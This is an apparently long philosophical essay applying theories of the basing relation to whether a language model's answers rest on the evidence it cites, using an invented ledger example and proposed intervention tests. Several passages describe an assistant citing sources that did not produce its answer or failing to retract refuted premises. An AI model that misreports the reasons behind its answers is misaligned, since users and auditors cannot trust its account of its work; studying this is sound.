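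In general, a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason is a direct and actual cause of the belief. McCain adds a sufficiency condition for cases where the question is whether good reasons contribute enough to the belief for it to be justified.

These conditions give the right result for the spilled tea. Whether the man saw his acquaintance makes no difference once the scald is held fixed, so the sighting is not a direct cause of his belief. The conditions also give the right result for the forty-page ledger, but only if the experimenter treats context length as a separate variable. The ledger makes no difference when the length is held fixed, but an experimenter who records only whether the ledger is present will wrongly count it as a direct cause. McCain wants the variables to include anything that might plausibly influence the belief, but with a language model it is hard to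 know in advance what those influences are.

Miracchi Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, object that the conditions also admit "widgets", mechanisms that take a person from a reason to a belief without her appreciating how the reason supports the belief. The general version seems to make the lettuce Wilt's basis for his belief about the Patriots. The fuller version excludes the lettuce because McCain restricts the set to reasons that justify the belief, but it would still admit a malfunction that happened to link a good reason to the right conclusion. The equivalent in a model might be a component that pushes the answer toward "twice" whenever the number 17 appears in the context. The ledger has an entry for 17 March, so removing the ledger would change the answer and restoring it would bring the answer back. To expose the component, the experimenter would have to change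 the date and leave both payments in place.

### The ledger case in numbers

Suppose an experimenter asks the assistant about the bill under four conditions and measures the probability of "paid twice" in each. The figures below are invented. The assistant answers "paid twice" when that probability is above 0.5 and "paid once" otherwise.

| In the context with the question | First assistant | Second assistant |
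|---|---|---|
| Ledger and remark | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Remark only | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ledger only | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The first assistant bases its answer on the remark. Removing the remark lowers the probability of "paid twice" from 0.96 to 0.41 with the ledger present and from 0.93 to 0.35 without it. The answer changes in both cases, so the remark is a direct cause and an actual cause. It is also sufficient, since the assistant still answers "paid twice" when it has only the remark.

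The ledger changes the probability of the answer by 3 points when the remark is present and 6 points when it is absent, neither of which is enough to change the answer. McCain counts a change in probability as enough for directness, so the ledger could meet that condition, but it isn't an actual cause. The test for actual causation has to leave the remark in place, because removing it would change the answer. With the remark in place, the assistant answers "paid twice" whether or not it has the ledger. So the answer isn't based on the ledger, even though the ledger is the better evidence and the assistant can cite both entries accurately.

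These figures also rule out the possibility that the remark merely directs the assistant to the right entries, as Adede's pointing directed So-Hyun to the dog, because the remark has almost the same effect when there is no ledger.

The result depends on the threshold, however. Suppose the assistant also flags an invoice for review whenever the probability of a double payment is at least 0.95. With both items, the probability is 0.96 and the assistant raises the flag, but with either item missing it does not. The flag is therefore based on the ledger and the remark together, although the answer "paid twice" is based on the remark alone. Researchers therefore have to specify which output they are asking about. Turri mentions that basing may come in degrees, with a belief based more on the reasons that are more central to causing it. A graded account would fit the probabilities better than a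 yes-or-no verdict. On that account, the first assistant's answer would be based very slightly on the ledger, provided that the extra 3 points don't come from the ledger's length.

### When either reason would have been enough

The second assistant's answer is overdetermined. Removing either the ledger or the remark lowers the probability of "paid twice" from 0.97 to 0.95, and the assistant still gives that answer. An experimenter who removed one item at a time would conclude that the answer was based on neither, but removing both lowers the probability to 0.20 and changes the answer to "paid once".

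Under McCain's conditions, the answer is based on both the ledger and the remark. To test the ledger, the experimenter may first remove the remark, because removing it alone leaves the answer unchanged. Removing the ledger as well then lowers the probability of "paid twice" from 0.95 to 0.20 and changes the answer, so the ledger is a direct and an actual cause. It is also sufficient, because the assistant answers "paid twice" when it has only the ledger. The same steps give the same result for the remark.

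McCain discusses a human case of this kind, in which Sally has good reasons for a belief but also badly wants it to be true, and either her reasons or her wishful thinking would have been enough to produce the belief. On a simple theory, an effect would not have happened without its cause, so her reasons did not cause the belief. McCain's conditions imply that the belief is based on her reasons despite the wishful thinking. He regards this as an advantage, since many ordinary beliefs probably have a bad cause as well as a good one.

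Testing a model this way requires a larger experiment. Covering every combination of present and absent items takes four runs for two items, but 1,024 for ten retrieved passages. A search that removes only one passage at a time can miss every basis.

Even all four probabilities may not settle the matter. An assistant that used the ledger only when the user had offered no opinion could produce almost the same figures as the second assistant. With both items present, its ledger would be a mere standby. Turri compares a standby reason to a baseball pitcher who sits in the clubhouse while his team wins. He would have pitched and won if the starter had been unavailable, but he made no difference to this victory. (Marshall Swain's counterfactual theory of basing would count some standby reasons as bases, which is one of Turri's objections to it.)

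McCain thinks the interventionist account can handle standby causes, but an experimenter would need to look inside the model. She could record the ledger's influence on the answer while both the ledger and the remark were present, hold that influence fixed, and then remove the remark's influence. If the assistant still answered "paid twice", the ledger's influence was already sufficient to produce the answer. If it switched to "paid once", the ledger had only been a standby cause.

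### Answers drawn from an intermediate step

Requiring directness means that basing is not *transitive*. In one of McCain's examples, Sally infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", then infers *t* from *q* and "if *q* then *t*". If her belief that *q* is held fixed, changing her belief that *p* makes no difference to whether she believes that *t*. So her belief that *t* is based on *q*, and her belief that *q* is based on *p*, but her belief that *t* is not based on *p*. McCain accepts this result and adds that the justification of her belief that *t* still depends on *p*, because *p* is one of her reasons for believing *q*.

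A model that writes out a chain of thought often has this structure. Suppose the assistant writes "two payments against this invoice, 3 and 17 March" and then answers "paid twice". The experimenter can keep that sentence and delete the ledger, or keep the ledger and change the sentence to "one payment". If only changing the sentence affects the answer, then on McCain's account the answer is based on the sentence and not on the ledger. An assistant that cites the ledger as its basis would be wrong, strictly speaking, even if it had copied the entries accurately.

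Many philosophers find the requirement of direct causation too strict. Ye gives the example of somebody who infers "*p* and *q*" from "*p* and *q* and *r*", then infers *p*. Intuitively, the belief that *p* is also based on "*p* and *q* and *r*". Miracchi Titus and Carter likewise point out that in complicated reasoning, people often reach a conclusion only after working out at length how their reasons support it. Directness also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the process. A ledger affects a model's answer only through activations, so if every activation counts as a variable, no document is a direct cause. McCain limits the variables mainly to mental states that could justify or undermine a belief. That might exclude most activations, but presumably not a pattern that encodes "two payments", since it supports the answer just as the written sentence does.

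For checking citations, it seems better to count an answer as based on a document even if the document affects it through an intermediate step, provided that the step carries over the relevant content. The experimenter can test this by changing the ledger before the assistant writes anything, then having it write both the sentence and the answer again. If a ledger with one payment leads it to write "one payment" and answer "paid once", the answer depended on the ledger's contents. If it still writes "two payments", perhaps because of the bookkeeper's remark, the answer may follow from the written sentence but was not based on the ledger.

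McCain's stricter verdict is still useful when the document changes later. If the bookkeeper deletes the 17 March entry after the assistant has written its sentence, and the assistant relies only on that sentence, it will keep answering "paid twice".

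## Whether judging something a good reason makes it one's reason

People often check beliefs they already hold. The bookkeeper might believe from a vague memory that the firm paid twice, then read the ledger and judge that the two entries show she is right. On some *doxastic* theories of basing, this sincere judgement is enough to make the entries her reason, even if they do nothing to produce or sustain her belief. If the same is true of language models, an assistant could answer "paid twice" because of her remark, and citing the ledger afterwards could help make the ledger its reason.

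### The superstitious lawyer

In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer published the best-known argument for this view, a counterexample to causal theories. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a lawyer defends a man accused of eight murders. The evidence indicates that the man committed the first seven, and everyone believes he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer comes to believe that his client is innocent of the eighth because fortune-telling cards, in which he has absolute faith, indicate it. He then re-examines the evidence and recognises that a complicated line of reasoning shows the client is innocent of that murder. But the murders are so grisly that he badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and only his faith in the cards, not the reasoning, can overcome that desire.

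The reasoning therefore neither produces nor sustains the lawyer's belief. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know through this reasoning that his client is innocent. If Lehrer is right, and knowledge requires a belief based on good reasons, then a belief can be based on a reason that doesn't cause it.

Goldman (1979), in *What is Justified Belief?*, read the example as an attack on causal requirements and rejected it. He found it intuitively wrong to credit the lawyer with knowledge, or even a justified belief, if he "fixes his belief solely as a result of the cards". Robert Audi objected that the lawyer would have believed something false if the cards had pointed to it. Korcz replies that we can imagine that the cards are completely reliable and that the lawyer knows this. His reply answers Audi but doesn't help much against Goldman, because the reasoning still plays no part in why the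 lawyer holds his belief, however reliable the cards are.

Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, defend Lehrer's verdict on basing with a simpler case. A lawyer has good evidence that her client is innocent and, by reasoning carefully, recognises that it is good evidence. But brain scientists have stopped such evidence from affecting whether she believes the client is innocent. Bondy and Carter say that she has still inferred her client's innocence from the evidence, and that inferring a conclusion from premises is enough to base it on them. On their account, she makes the inference if she believes the premises and the conclusion, and also believes that her belief in the premises is a good reason for her belief in the conclusion. They allow that Lehrer's original lawyer may lack knowledge, since he could easily have drawn a different card.

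Bondy and Carter challenge causal theorists to explain why it should matter that a reason has no effect if the person has made a normal inference. A causal theorist could answer that an inference with no effect on the person's beliefs is not a normal one. For the reader of a citation, the effect matters for a more practical reason. The scientists' lawyer would still believe in her client's innocence if the evidence changed, so nobody could learn anything about the evidence from her belief. She may still be justified, but a bookkeeper who relies on an assistant's answer to learn what the ledger contains needs the ledger to have affected that answer.

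### Reasons that would have caused the belief

Marshall Swain tried to accept Lehrer's verdict and keep a broadly causal theory. He proposed that a belief can be based on a reason that did not cause it but, in a certain sense, would have done. He called such a reason a *pseudo-overdeterminant*. A reason is a pseudo-overdeterminant of a belief if

1. the reason is not a cause of the belief, and
2. if none of the belief's actual causes had occurred, but the reason and the belief had both occurred anyway, the reason would have caused the belief.

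For the second condition, Swain asks us to imagine that there was no card reading and that the lawyer believes in his client's innocence anyway. The condition has to include the belief because, without the cards, the lawyer would think his client guilty. In the imagined case, he can't have the strong desire to see one killer blamed for everything, because it would have prevented the belief. Without the desire, nothing stops the reasoning from convincing him, so Swain counts the reasoning as a basis of the lawyer's actual belief.

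To apply this to the assistant, an experimenter could delete the bookkeeper's remark and look only at the replies that still read "paid twice". If the ledger produced those replies, it would also count as a basis of the original answer, even if the remark alone produced that answer. The ledger would not count as a basis if the random draw produced those replies.

Tolliver (1982) argued in *Basing Beliefs on Reasons* that causal analyses such as Swain's are both too strong and too weak. In his best-known objection, a physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time a full swing takes. She also knows that she could calculate the length from the period. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But Tolliver says that if she had not measured the length and had still held both beliefs, her belief about the period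 would have caused her belief about the length. On Swain's theory, each belief is therefore a basis of the other.

A model can easily cite as evidence something it inferred from the conclusion it is defending. Suppose the assistant concludes that the firm paid a £400 bill twice and infers from this that the supplier's account must be £400 in credit. When the bookkeeper asks how it knows about the double payment, it cites the credit. The credit would be evidence of a double payment if somebody had found it independently, but the assistant inferred it from the double payment.

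Korcz adds a case in which the lawyer rejects the good reasoning. The way the cards fall convinces her that her client is innocent purely because of his character, so she dismisses the evidence that he could not have obtained the murder weapon. Without the cards, her doubts would disappear and the evidence would persuade her. Swain's theory therefore seems to imply that her belief is based on an argument she has considered and dismissed. It could also imply that an assistant relied on a ledger it had set aside as unreliable.

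### Tolliver's account

Tolliver drops the requirement that the reason cause the belief. On his account, a person bases a belief on a reason if she accepts both, believes that the reason is evidence for the belief, and would become more confident that the belief is at least as likely to be true as she now thinks it is if she were learning of the reason for the first time. The third condition is meant to determine which of the two supports the other. According to Tolliver, learning the period would not make the student more confident about the length, because she needed the length to calculate the period.

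Tolliver's account and McCain's interventionist one can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In the earlier invented example, adding the ledger raised the first assistant's probability of "paid twice" by 3 points, but by McCain's conditions the assistant based its answer on the remark alone. On Tolliver's account, the ledger is a basis of the answer if that probability measures the assistant's confidence and the assistant also judges the entries to be evidence.

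A person may also judge that one belief supports another only because someone told them so. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ezekiel belongs to a religious cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. When Exidor declares that Ezekiel's faith in God supports all his other beliefs, Ezekiel accepts this. But it would be absurd to conclude that his beliefs about the weather and his shoe size are now based on his belief in God.

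### Korcz's two routes

Korcz's account, which he published in 2000, allows a reason to become the basis of a belief by either of two routes, provided that the person still has the reason. In simplified form, they are:

1. *Causation*: the reason helps to produce or sustain the belief through a chain of beliefs, perceptions and inferences, and the person has not rejected the reason.
2. *Judgement*: the person judges, or is directly aware, that the reason is a good one for the belief. Both the reason and the belief help to cause this judgement, through the same kind of chain, and she makes no contrary judgement.

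Lehrer's lawyer qualifies by the second route, because he worked through the reasoning and judged it good. Ezekiel does not, because his judgement came from Exidor and not from the beliefs it was about. Korcz argues that basing a belief on a reason means taking proper account of it as evidence, and that people can do this either by letting it influence them or by reflecting on it. This is his reply to the possible objection that he has simply joined two theories to avoid counterexamples.

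A citation that comes after the answer could in principle satisfy the second route. When the assistant writes the citation, the ledger and the words "paid twice" are both in its context and can affect what it writes next. But a citation need not express a judgement. Training may have given the assistant a habit of attaching the nearest matching entry to any claim about money. Or a standing instruction may state that the ledger supports all the assistant's answers and that it should always cite the ledger, in which case the instruction has the same role as Exidor.

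An experimenter could separate these possibilities by starting the reply with the fixed words "paid twice" and varying the ledger. The first ledger could list two payments against the invoice, the second only one, and the third two payments against different invoices. If the assistant cites entries from all three with equal assurance, the citation doesn't express a judgement about support. If it cites the first ledger but corrects itself when given the other two, it is distinguishing entries that support the answer from entries that merely mention the supplier. The experimenter should also fix the answer as "paid once" and check that the assistant stops citing the two payments as support.

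This difference matters to the bookkeeper even if the remark produced the answer in every case. If the assistant would have corrected itself, its reply as a whole depends on the ledger, although the first two words do not.

Sincerely judging that the entries support the answer is different from judging that they produced it. Korcz describes Wiley, whose head is full of roadrunners because he has spent so long looking at pictures of them. He sees a blur cross a desert road and concludes that it was a roadrunner, because he knows that most small blurs there are. When someone asks how he knows, he sincerely appeals to a clear view of the bird that he never had. He is right that it was a roadrunner but wrong about his reason for believing it. An assistant that writes "the ledger lists two payments" is making a claim about the ledger, which the bookkeeper can check. If it writes "I answered this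 way because the ledger lists two payments", it is also making a claim about its own processing, and it could be mistaken about that, as Wiley was about his reason.

### Citations that become reasons afterwards

A citation at the end of the assistant's reply changes nothing about how the answer arose. If the conversation continues, however, the citation remains in the context and can affect everything the assistant writes afterwards.

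Suppose the bookkeeper next writes, "Sorry, I was thinking of a different supplier." Her remark no longer gives the assistant any reason to think the firm paid this bill twice. If the assistant now stands by "paid twice" because of the two entries in the ledger, the ledger has become the basis of its answer, although its first answer came from the remark.

The assistant might also stand by "paid twice" only because it has already written those words. To test this, the experimenter could keep the first answer but change both the ledger and the citation to show one payment. If the assistant still stands by its answer, it is probably repeating itself. Changing the citation alone would show whether the later answer depends on the citation or on a fresh reading of the ledger. A mistaken citation can also become a reason for what the assistant writes later. If the assistant misquotes an amount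 and relies on the misquotation when it drafts the refund letter, the letter will contain the mistake even though the ledger is correct.

### Withdrawing the cited reason

In *The problem of the basing relation*, Evans starts from the observation that beliefs stand or fall with their bases. This suggests that we can test a model without access to its activations by withdrawing or refuting the reason it cited and seeing whether its later answer changes. For example, the bookkeeper could tell the assistant that the entry of 17 March was a clerical error and ask again how many times the firm paid. By this test, Lehrer's lawyer does not base his belief on the reasoning, since he would still trust the cards if somebody refuted the reasoning.

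The result is easy to misread in both directions. A correction from the bookkeeper also suggests that she has changed her mind, so an assistant that defers to her may switch to "paid once" without considering the entry. One control is to have her withdraw an entry unrelated to the invoice, in the same tone. Another is to have her withdraw the 17 March entry while insisting that she still thinks the firm paid twice.

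If the answer stays the same, the assistant may have had a second reason all along, or may have found a new one. Korcz's account allows for such shifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who reasons that great poets are always revolutionaries, that Pablo Neruda was a revolutionary, and that Neruda was therefore a great poet. He later notices that the inference is invalid, but by then he has learned that Neruda won the Nobel Prize, which he thinks only great poets win, so he keeps his belief on that new basis. An assistant that keeps its answer and moves to a new citation may be doing the same. But if it does so each time the bookkeeper refutes a citation, however weak the replacement, it becomes much more likely that the answer was not based on any of the citations.

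Withdrawing a reason after the assistant has answered tests only what its later answer depends on. To learn what the first answer depended on, the experimenter has to delete the entry and rerun the conversation from before the assistant replied.

### Giving a reason as undertaking a commitment

Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to undertake a commitment, which gives other people standing to draw out its consequences and hold the speaker to them. A reason for a claim is a further claim that can entitle the speaker to make it. She can lose that entitlement if she accepts something incompatible with her reason, and she then has to repair or withdraw what she said. On this view, thinking of a reason after reaching the conclusion doesn't make the reason defective, as long as the speaker answers for it from then on.

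Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to one answer from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. In November 2025 he asked it whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It recommended regulation over a ban, on the grounds that adults should be free to choose, that these companions can provide "genuine comfort", and that the risks are manageable.

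In his first probe, Muhammad used morally loaded terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy", to ask the model to reconsider. The model accepted these as serious concerns and called for stronger regulation, but still opposed a ban, comparing AI companions to social media and dating apps. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely people, the appeal to free choice is weaker, and that the model neither revised that premise nor explained why its comparison still held.

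Muhammad's second probe is a version of the withdrawal test. He stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health, which undercuts the model's earlier claim about comfort. The model acknowledged the conflict and wrote that prohibition "becomes more defensible" if the harms are severe and widespread. But it treated the findings as hypothetical and never wrote that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a rational speaker would revise her commitments without clearly revising its own.

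However, the second probe did change the answer from a flat recommendation against bans to a conditional one. This is some evidence that the original recommendation was based on the claim about comfort, or at least on the balance of benefit and harm. It also seems reasonable to treat findings as hypothetical when a user stipulates them without naming a study. Muhammad considers the objection that many people would hedge in the same way. He replies that people belong to a lasting practice in which others can later hold them to what they said, and he finds no comparable sense in which the model is bound by its earlier answers.

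He also grants that his test is narrow and his standard strict. He can't tell from one exchange whether the response reflects a settled tendency or chance, and another run might have produced a plain retraction. He also didn't try refuting a claim that the recommendation didn't depend on, so the change might reflect a general readiness to accommodate the user. Repeating both kinds of refutation many times, on questions with checkable answers, would show whether the model gives up its conclusions when the particular reasons it cited for them are refuted.

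## Whether a reason must still exist to be the basis

Suppose the bookkeeper reads the ledger in March and concludes from the two entries that the firm paid the supplier twice. By October she has forgotten the entries and that she ever looked at them. She still believes the firm paid twice, but she can't say why. Her belief might still be based on the ledger, on something else she has now, or on nothing. A similar question arises when an assistant cites a document that is no longer in its context, but philosophers have mostly discussed the question in relation to human memory.

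It matters little here whether the ledger still exists. She still has her reason if she remembers both entries, even if the firm shredded the ledger in April, but she no longer has that reason if she has completely forgotten the ledger, even if it is still in a cupboard.

### Having a reason and having had one

Three claims about reasons and time are easy to confuse:

- *Possession*: a belief is based on a reason only if the person has the reason now.
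- *Sustaining*: a belief is based on a reason only if the reason is keeping the belief in place now.
- *Origin*: a belief can be based on a reason that caused it in the past, even if the person has since lost the reason.

The *present-existence requirement* is the possession claim extended to cover acts as well as beliefs. The sustaining claim is stricter than the possession claim. If the bookkeeper still remembers both entries in October but now believes there was a double payment only because the supplier has admitted it, she still has her old reason, but it no longer sustains her belief.

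The definitions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects differ on these claims. McCain requires a reason to be a direct cause of the belief at the time in question. What the bookkeeper read in March can affect her belief in October only through what she has retained, so it isn't a direct cause. Korcz allows the causation to have ended and Tolliver requires none, but both require the person to still have the reason. Swain, by contrast, counts reasons that a person "has (or had)", so if having the reason in March helped cause her belief in October, the belief is still based on it.

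| Account | Must she still have the reason? | Must it be causing the belief now? |
|---|---|---|
| McCain | Yes | Yes |
| Korcz | Yes | No |
| Tolliver | Yes | No |
| Swain | No | No |

The encyclopedia uses the belief that tigers are native to Asia to show why the origin claim is attractive. Most people can't remember how they came to believe this, yet they seem justified. One explanation is that the belief is still based on whatever first caused it. Another is that they now have a different reason, for example that the belief feels certain and that feeling has usually been right.

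### An argument for the present-existence requirement

One argument for the requirement runs as follows:

1. The basis of a belief explains why the person holds it now.
2. A reason she no longer has explains nothing about the present except through what it left behind.
3. So her belief is now based on what the reason left behind, and not on the reason itself.

The first premise is plausible, but a cause can explain a present state either by sustaining it or by having produced it. A rope explains why a plant is hanging, and the plant falls if somebody cuts the rope. A boot explains why there is a footprint in the mud, and the footprint stays after the boot has gone. If beliefs are like hanging plants, something must sustain them at every moment. If they are like footprints, the ledger could explain what the bookkeeper believes in October without having any effect that month. People can replace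 one basis with another, but that doesn't show that the original cause stops being the basis when nothing has replaced it.

The second premise seems right, although it is hard to say what a lost reason leaves behind. Philosophers have often supposed that a past experience leaves a trace in the brain, which later causes the memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory, research on how people construct their memories has intensified the debate over this idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* reports that psychologists have generally abandoned the picture of memory as a storehouse. Memory selects from the information it receives, expands on parts of it, and combines it with background knowledge and details of the situation in which the person recalls it. So the ledger may not have left a separate record in the bookkeeper's mind.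 But this research gives no reason to think the ledger could affect her in October without having changed her in some way.

The argument's weak point is its final step, which assumes that if one thing explains a belief only through another, the belief is based only on the second. This is the requirement of directness again, which many philosophers reject. If the ledger left behind only the belief that the firm paid twice, the step also has the awkward consequence that the bookkeeper's belief has no basis, since a belief can't be its own basis.

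*Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (Frise 2016) presents a thought experiment in which Smith formed a justified belief a few weeks ago and has forgotten all his evidence for it. At noon today, an exact mental duplicate of Smith pops into existence, with the same beliefs and apparent memories. If the bookkeeper had such a duplicate, the two of them would answer every question about the payments in the same way, though only the bookkeeper had ever read the ledger. So the argument does establish that, once we fix what the ledger left in her mind, the ledger makes no further difference to what she thinks or does. But her belief could still be based on the ledger even though her duplicate's is not.

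It therefore seems best to distinguish direct from indirect bases. Only what she still has in October can sustain her belief then. The ledger can still be an *indirect* basis if what she retained preserved its content, just as it can when an assistant answers from a sentence it wrote about the ledger.

### Goldman's cases of forgotten evidence

Goldman presents two cases that challenge the view that only a person's present states can justify her memory beliefs. Sakuragi (2024) discusses both in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*. In the first, Sally read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. A year later she still believes it but can't recall where she learned it, and she has found no other evidence for or against it. Goldman judges that her belief is still justified and that, if it is true, she knows it.

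In the second case, Sally got the same belief from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and has forgotten the source too. She also believes that she learned most of what she remembers properly. Goldman judges her belief about broccoli not justified, because the tabloid was her only source.

The two cases together create a dilemma. If the first Sally's belief is justified because she seems to remember that broccoli is healthy, then the second Sally's belief is also justified, since she seems to remember it too. If the first Sally's belief is instead justified by some support that only she has, such as a second article, then most memory beliefs would be unjustified, because most people have no such support for most of what they remember.

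Goldman judges whether each belief is justified, which doesn't settle what either belief is based on. To conclude anything about basing, we would have to add the premise that a justified belief is always based on a good reason. Given that premise, if the first Sally has no other good reason, her belief must still be based on the article she has forgotten, so the present-existence requirement is false. Someone who accepts the requirement can look for a good reason that Sally has now, or deny that a justified belief always needs a present basis.

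According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Moon defends a denial of this kind about knowledge. He argues that people still know a great deal while asleep, but their beliefs have no evidential basis during that time, so knowledge doesn't require one. The argument is less persuasive when someone's evidence is merely stored. If the bookkeeper could recite both entries on waking, her belief may still have had a basis overnight.

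### Looking for a reason she has now

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who hold that justification depends on a person's evidence, suggest that Sally does have present evidence. Remembering usually comes with a feeling of confidence, and this feeling could support what she remembers. If they are right, Sally's belief is justified, but it is now based on that feeling instead of the newspaper.

People who started with no evidence can have the same feeling. Michael Huemer imagines someone who adopts a belief by wishful thinking and the next day seems to remember that it is true. It would be strange if forgetting where the belief came from had made it justified. The feeling also can't support a belief when the person isn't thinking about it. Conee and Feldman later appealed to a person's disposition to recall something as known, which she has even when she isn't recalling it, but a wishful thinker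 can have that disposition too.

Sakuragi uses a wider set of dispositions to separate the two Sallys. On his view, beliefs tend to disappear unless other knowledge and habits support them. If an old friend's eight-digit telephone number kept coming to mind and felt familiar, but you couldn't connect it with anything else you know, you would probably stop treating it as a memory over the years, and eventually it would stop coming to mind.

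The Sally who read the *New York Times* probably still has the habits that led her to a good source. She can tell reliable publications from unreliable ones, and she has probably come across more good evidence about broccoli. The Sally who read the *National Enquirer* probably still trusts tabloids, so any new evidence she has found is likely to be bad too. Sakuragi accepts that the first Sally's belief would no longer be justified if she had lost everything except her tendency to seem to remember. He thinks such cases are rare, because people tend to forget a belief completely once they have lost everything that supported it.

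That is a claim about how human memory works, and his examples make it plausible but don't show how often it holds. A careful reader could also pick up one belief from a tabloid in a waiting room and forget where she got it. Her general habits are as good as the first Sally's, so what matters is whether they now support this belief. Sakuragi admits that it is hard to say when a belief comes to depend on improved habits. It also seems wrong to call the habits her reason, because being good at choosing newspapers isn't evidence about broccoli. Her belief may now be based on new evidence if her habits have led her to some. Otherwise, the habits may explain why she still has the belief without giving it a new basis.

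### Letting the past count

According to *preservationism*, a belief that was justified when formed and has been kept in memory is still justified unless the person has acquired a reason to give it up. This explains both of Goldman's verdicts, since the belief from the *New York Times* was justified when formed and the belief from the *National Enquirer* was not. Because preservationism is only about justification, a preservationist could say either that Sally's belief is still based on the article or that it now has no basis and doesn't need one.

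Frise argues that preservationists can't explain what happens when someone discredits forgotten evidence. In Frise's example, Brown learned something years ago from the textbook *United States History*. She still believes it but has forgotten her evidence and its source. Today she discovers that the textbook is mostly false. Another woman has the same belief and makes the same discovery, but she got the belief from a different book, which she has also forgotten.

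If the discovery removes Brown's justification, she has no way to tell, and the other woman keeps hers although everything seems the same to both of them. Frise finds this implausible. If Brown remains justified, people who formed the belief from that textbook before the discovery and forgot the source may keep it, although nobody could now justifiably form it from the same book. Frise calls this oddity "grandfathering", after the practice of exempting existing cases from a new rule.

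The oddity is easier to resolve for somebody deciding whether to rely on Brown. A listener who knows that she got her belief from *United States History* should stop relying on her word, even if Brown herself has no reason to change her mind. The textbook's unreliability matters to the listener because the book is still an indirect basis of Brown's belief. Whether Brown is justified depends partly on what we can expect of somebody who has forgotten her source.

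Frise also considers Black, who has a justified belief in memory, but when somebody asks him about it, nothing comes to mind. A second man in the same position recalls the answer vividly, and a third recalls it only dimly. The third man seems less justified than the second. If Black's failure to recall the answer doesn't reduce his justification, preservationists should say that he is as justified as the second man, and so more justified than the third, who did remember. They could say instead that the failure weakens Black's justification because it suggests that he has lost the disposition to recall the answer. But if justification requires that disposition, it may be simpler to say with Conee and Feldman that the disposition provides the justification, without appealing to the past. Frise offers this as a reason to doubt preservationism, but doesn't endorse Conee and Feldman's view.

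Owens (1999), in *The Authority of Memory*, also holds that past reasoning can support a present belief. He agrees that people need reasons for their beliefs but denies that having a reason means being able to produce evidence now. A belief can be well grounded in reasoning that the person can no longer repeat, and the person need not invent a substitute. "We are not creatures of the moment", he writes, and inquiry would stall if people had to retrace their steps each time they relied on an earlier result.

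This makes it less clear what "has" means in the present-existence requirement. If the bookkeeper's reasoning in March still counts as hers in October, we might say she has her reason even though she can't recall it. That may fairly describe her entitlement to the belief. But reading "has" this way would make the requirement much weaker, and she still couldn't tell an auditor what the ledger contained or notice that a correction to it affected her belief.

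### When the forgotten reason was bad

Dogramaci's *Forget and Forgive* discusses Joe, a coffee addict who came to believe that coffee is good for him purely because he wanted it to be true. He has since forgotten how he formed the belief. If the belief is now rational, Joe has laundered it just by forgetting, as a criminal launders money. If it is irrational, he is stuck with an irrational belief that he has no reason to change. Dogramaci observes that many philosophers decide whether such a belief is rational by intuition alone, and that those who agree in other debates about justification often disagree about this one.

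He argues that we call beliefs irrational mainly to improve the testimony we give one another, by getting people to correct unreliable ways of forming beliefs. Criticising people while they are thinking wishfully serves this purpose. But he thinks criticising Joe's belief now would not make Joe or anybody else less prone to wishful thinking, so he concludes that we should count the belief as rational.

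Perhaps "irrational" can be used correctly without serving this purpose. But even if Dogramaci is right and forgetting excuses Joe from criticism, it doesn't give his belief, which came from a wish, a better basis. Dogramaci himself describes Joe as an unreliable testifier, and a friend deciding whether to drink more coffee learns nothing about its effects from Joe's opinion.

Being based on its original source is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief to be justified. If Sally has forgotten the *New York Times* article but has since read three others, her belief can be justified even if the first article no longer sustains it. On Swain's account, the belief from the *National Enquirer* can still be based on the tabloid, which would help explain why it is unjustified.

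### Memory and a diary

If remembering something were like reading a message from one's earlier self, the present-existence requirement would be easy to satisfy, because the message would exist now and could be the basis of the belief even if the original evidence were gone. In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett answers no. He begins with a detective who examines the clues, concludes that Professor Plum committed the murder, and later reports this to the chief of police without recalling the clues. The chief has to take the detective's word for it. Barnett asks whether the detective, when he relies on his memory, is also taking his own earlier word.

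Suppose the bookkeeper finds a diary entry in her own handwriting, dated 20 March, that reads "The firm paid that supplier twice." She has forgotten the ledger, the payments and writing the entry, and she had no opinion about the matter until she read it. If she now believes that the firm paid twice, it is because she read it in her diary and thinks she was careful about such things. She would treat a note from a trusted colleague in much the same way. Her belief is based directly on the entry and only indirectly on the ledger. If somebody had forged the entry, she would have formed the same belief for the same reason, but the ledger would have played no part.

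When she ordinarily remembers that the firm paid twice, she seems simply to keep a belief she has held all along, rather than infer that it is probably true from the fact that she believed it in March. Her belief need not be based on any premise about her earlier self, so the diary example doesn't show that every memory belief has a present basis.

The diary entry also leaves out what her conclusion was based on in March. She might have read the ledger or been repeating a suspicion. If she now tells an auditor that her belief is based on the ledger, she is guessing, even if she is right. If the entry listed both payments and she learned that the 17 March payment was a clerical error, she could see that she no longer had a reason to think the firm had paid twice. With only the shorter entry, she might not realise that the correction had anything to do with her belief.

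## Evidence removed from the context during a task

A language model working on a long task can end up relying on a short note about a document it can no longer read, like the bookkeeper with her diary. Suppose she sends her ledger to the supplier and asks for a refund of one of her two £400 payments. The supplier's *agent*, a language model that can take actions such as sending money, reads the ledger and then handles other customers' complaints. When the agent's context fills up, the supplier's software replaces the ledger with the line "two payments found". The agent then issues the refund, and an auditor asks what the refund was based on.

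### How evidence leaves the context

The software around a model resends the whole conversation with every new message, as Waites (2026) explains in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*. Waites puts the limit on the conversation's length at about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for most models in March 2026, and perhaps a million for the largest. An academic paper is roughly 10,000 tokens, so thirty papers are too many for most models.

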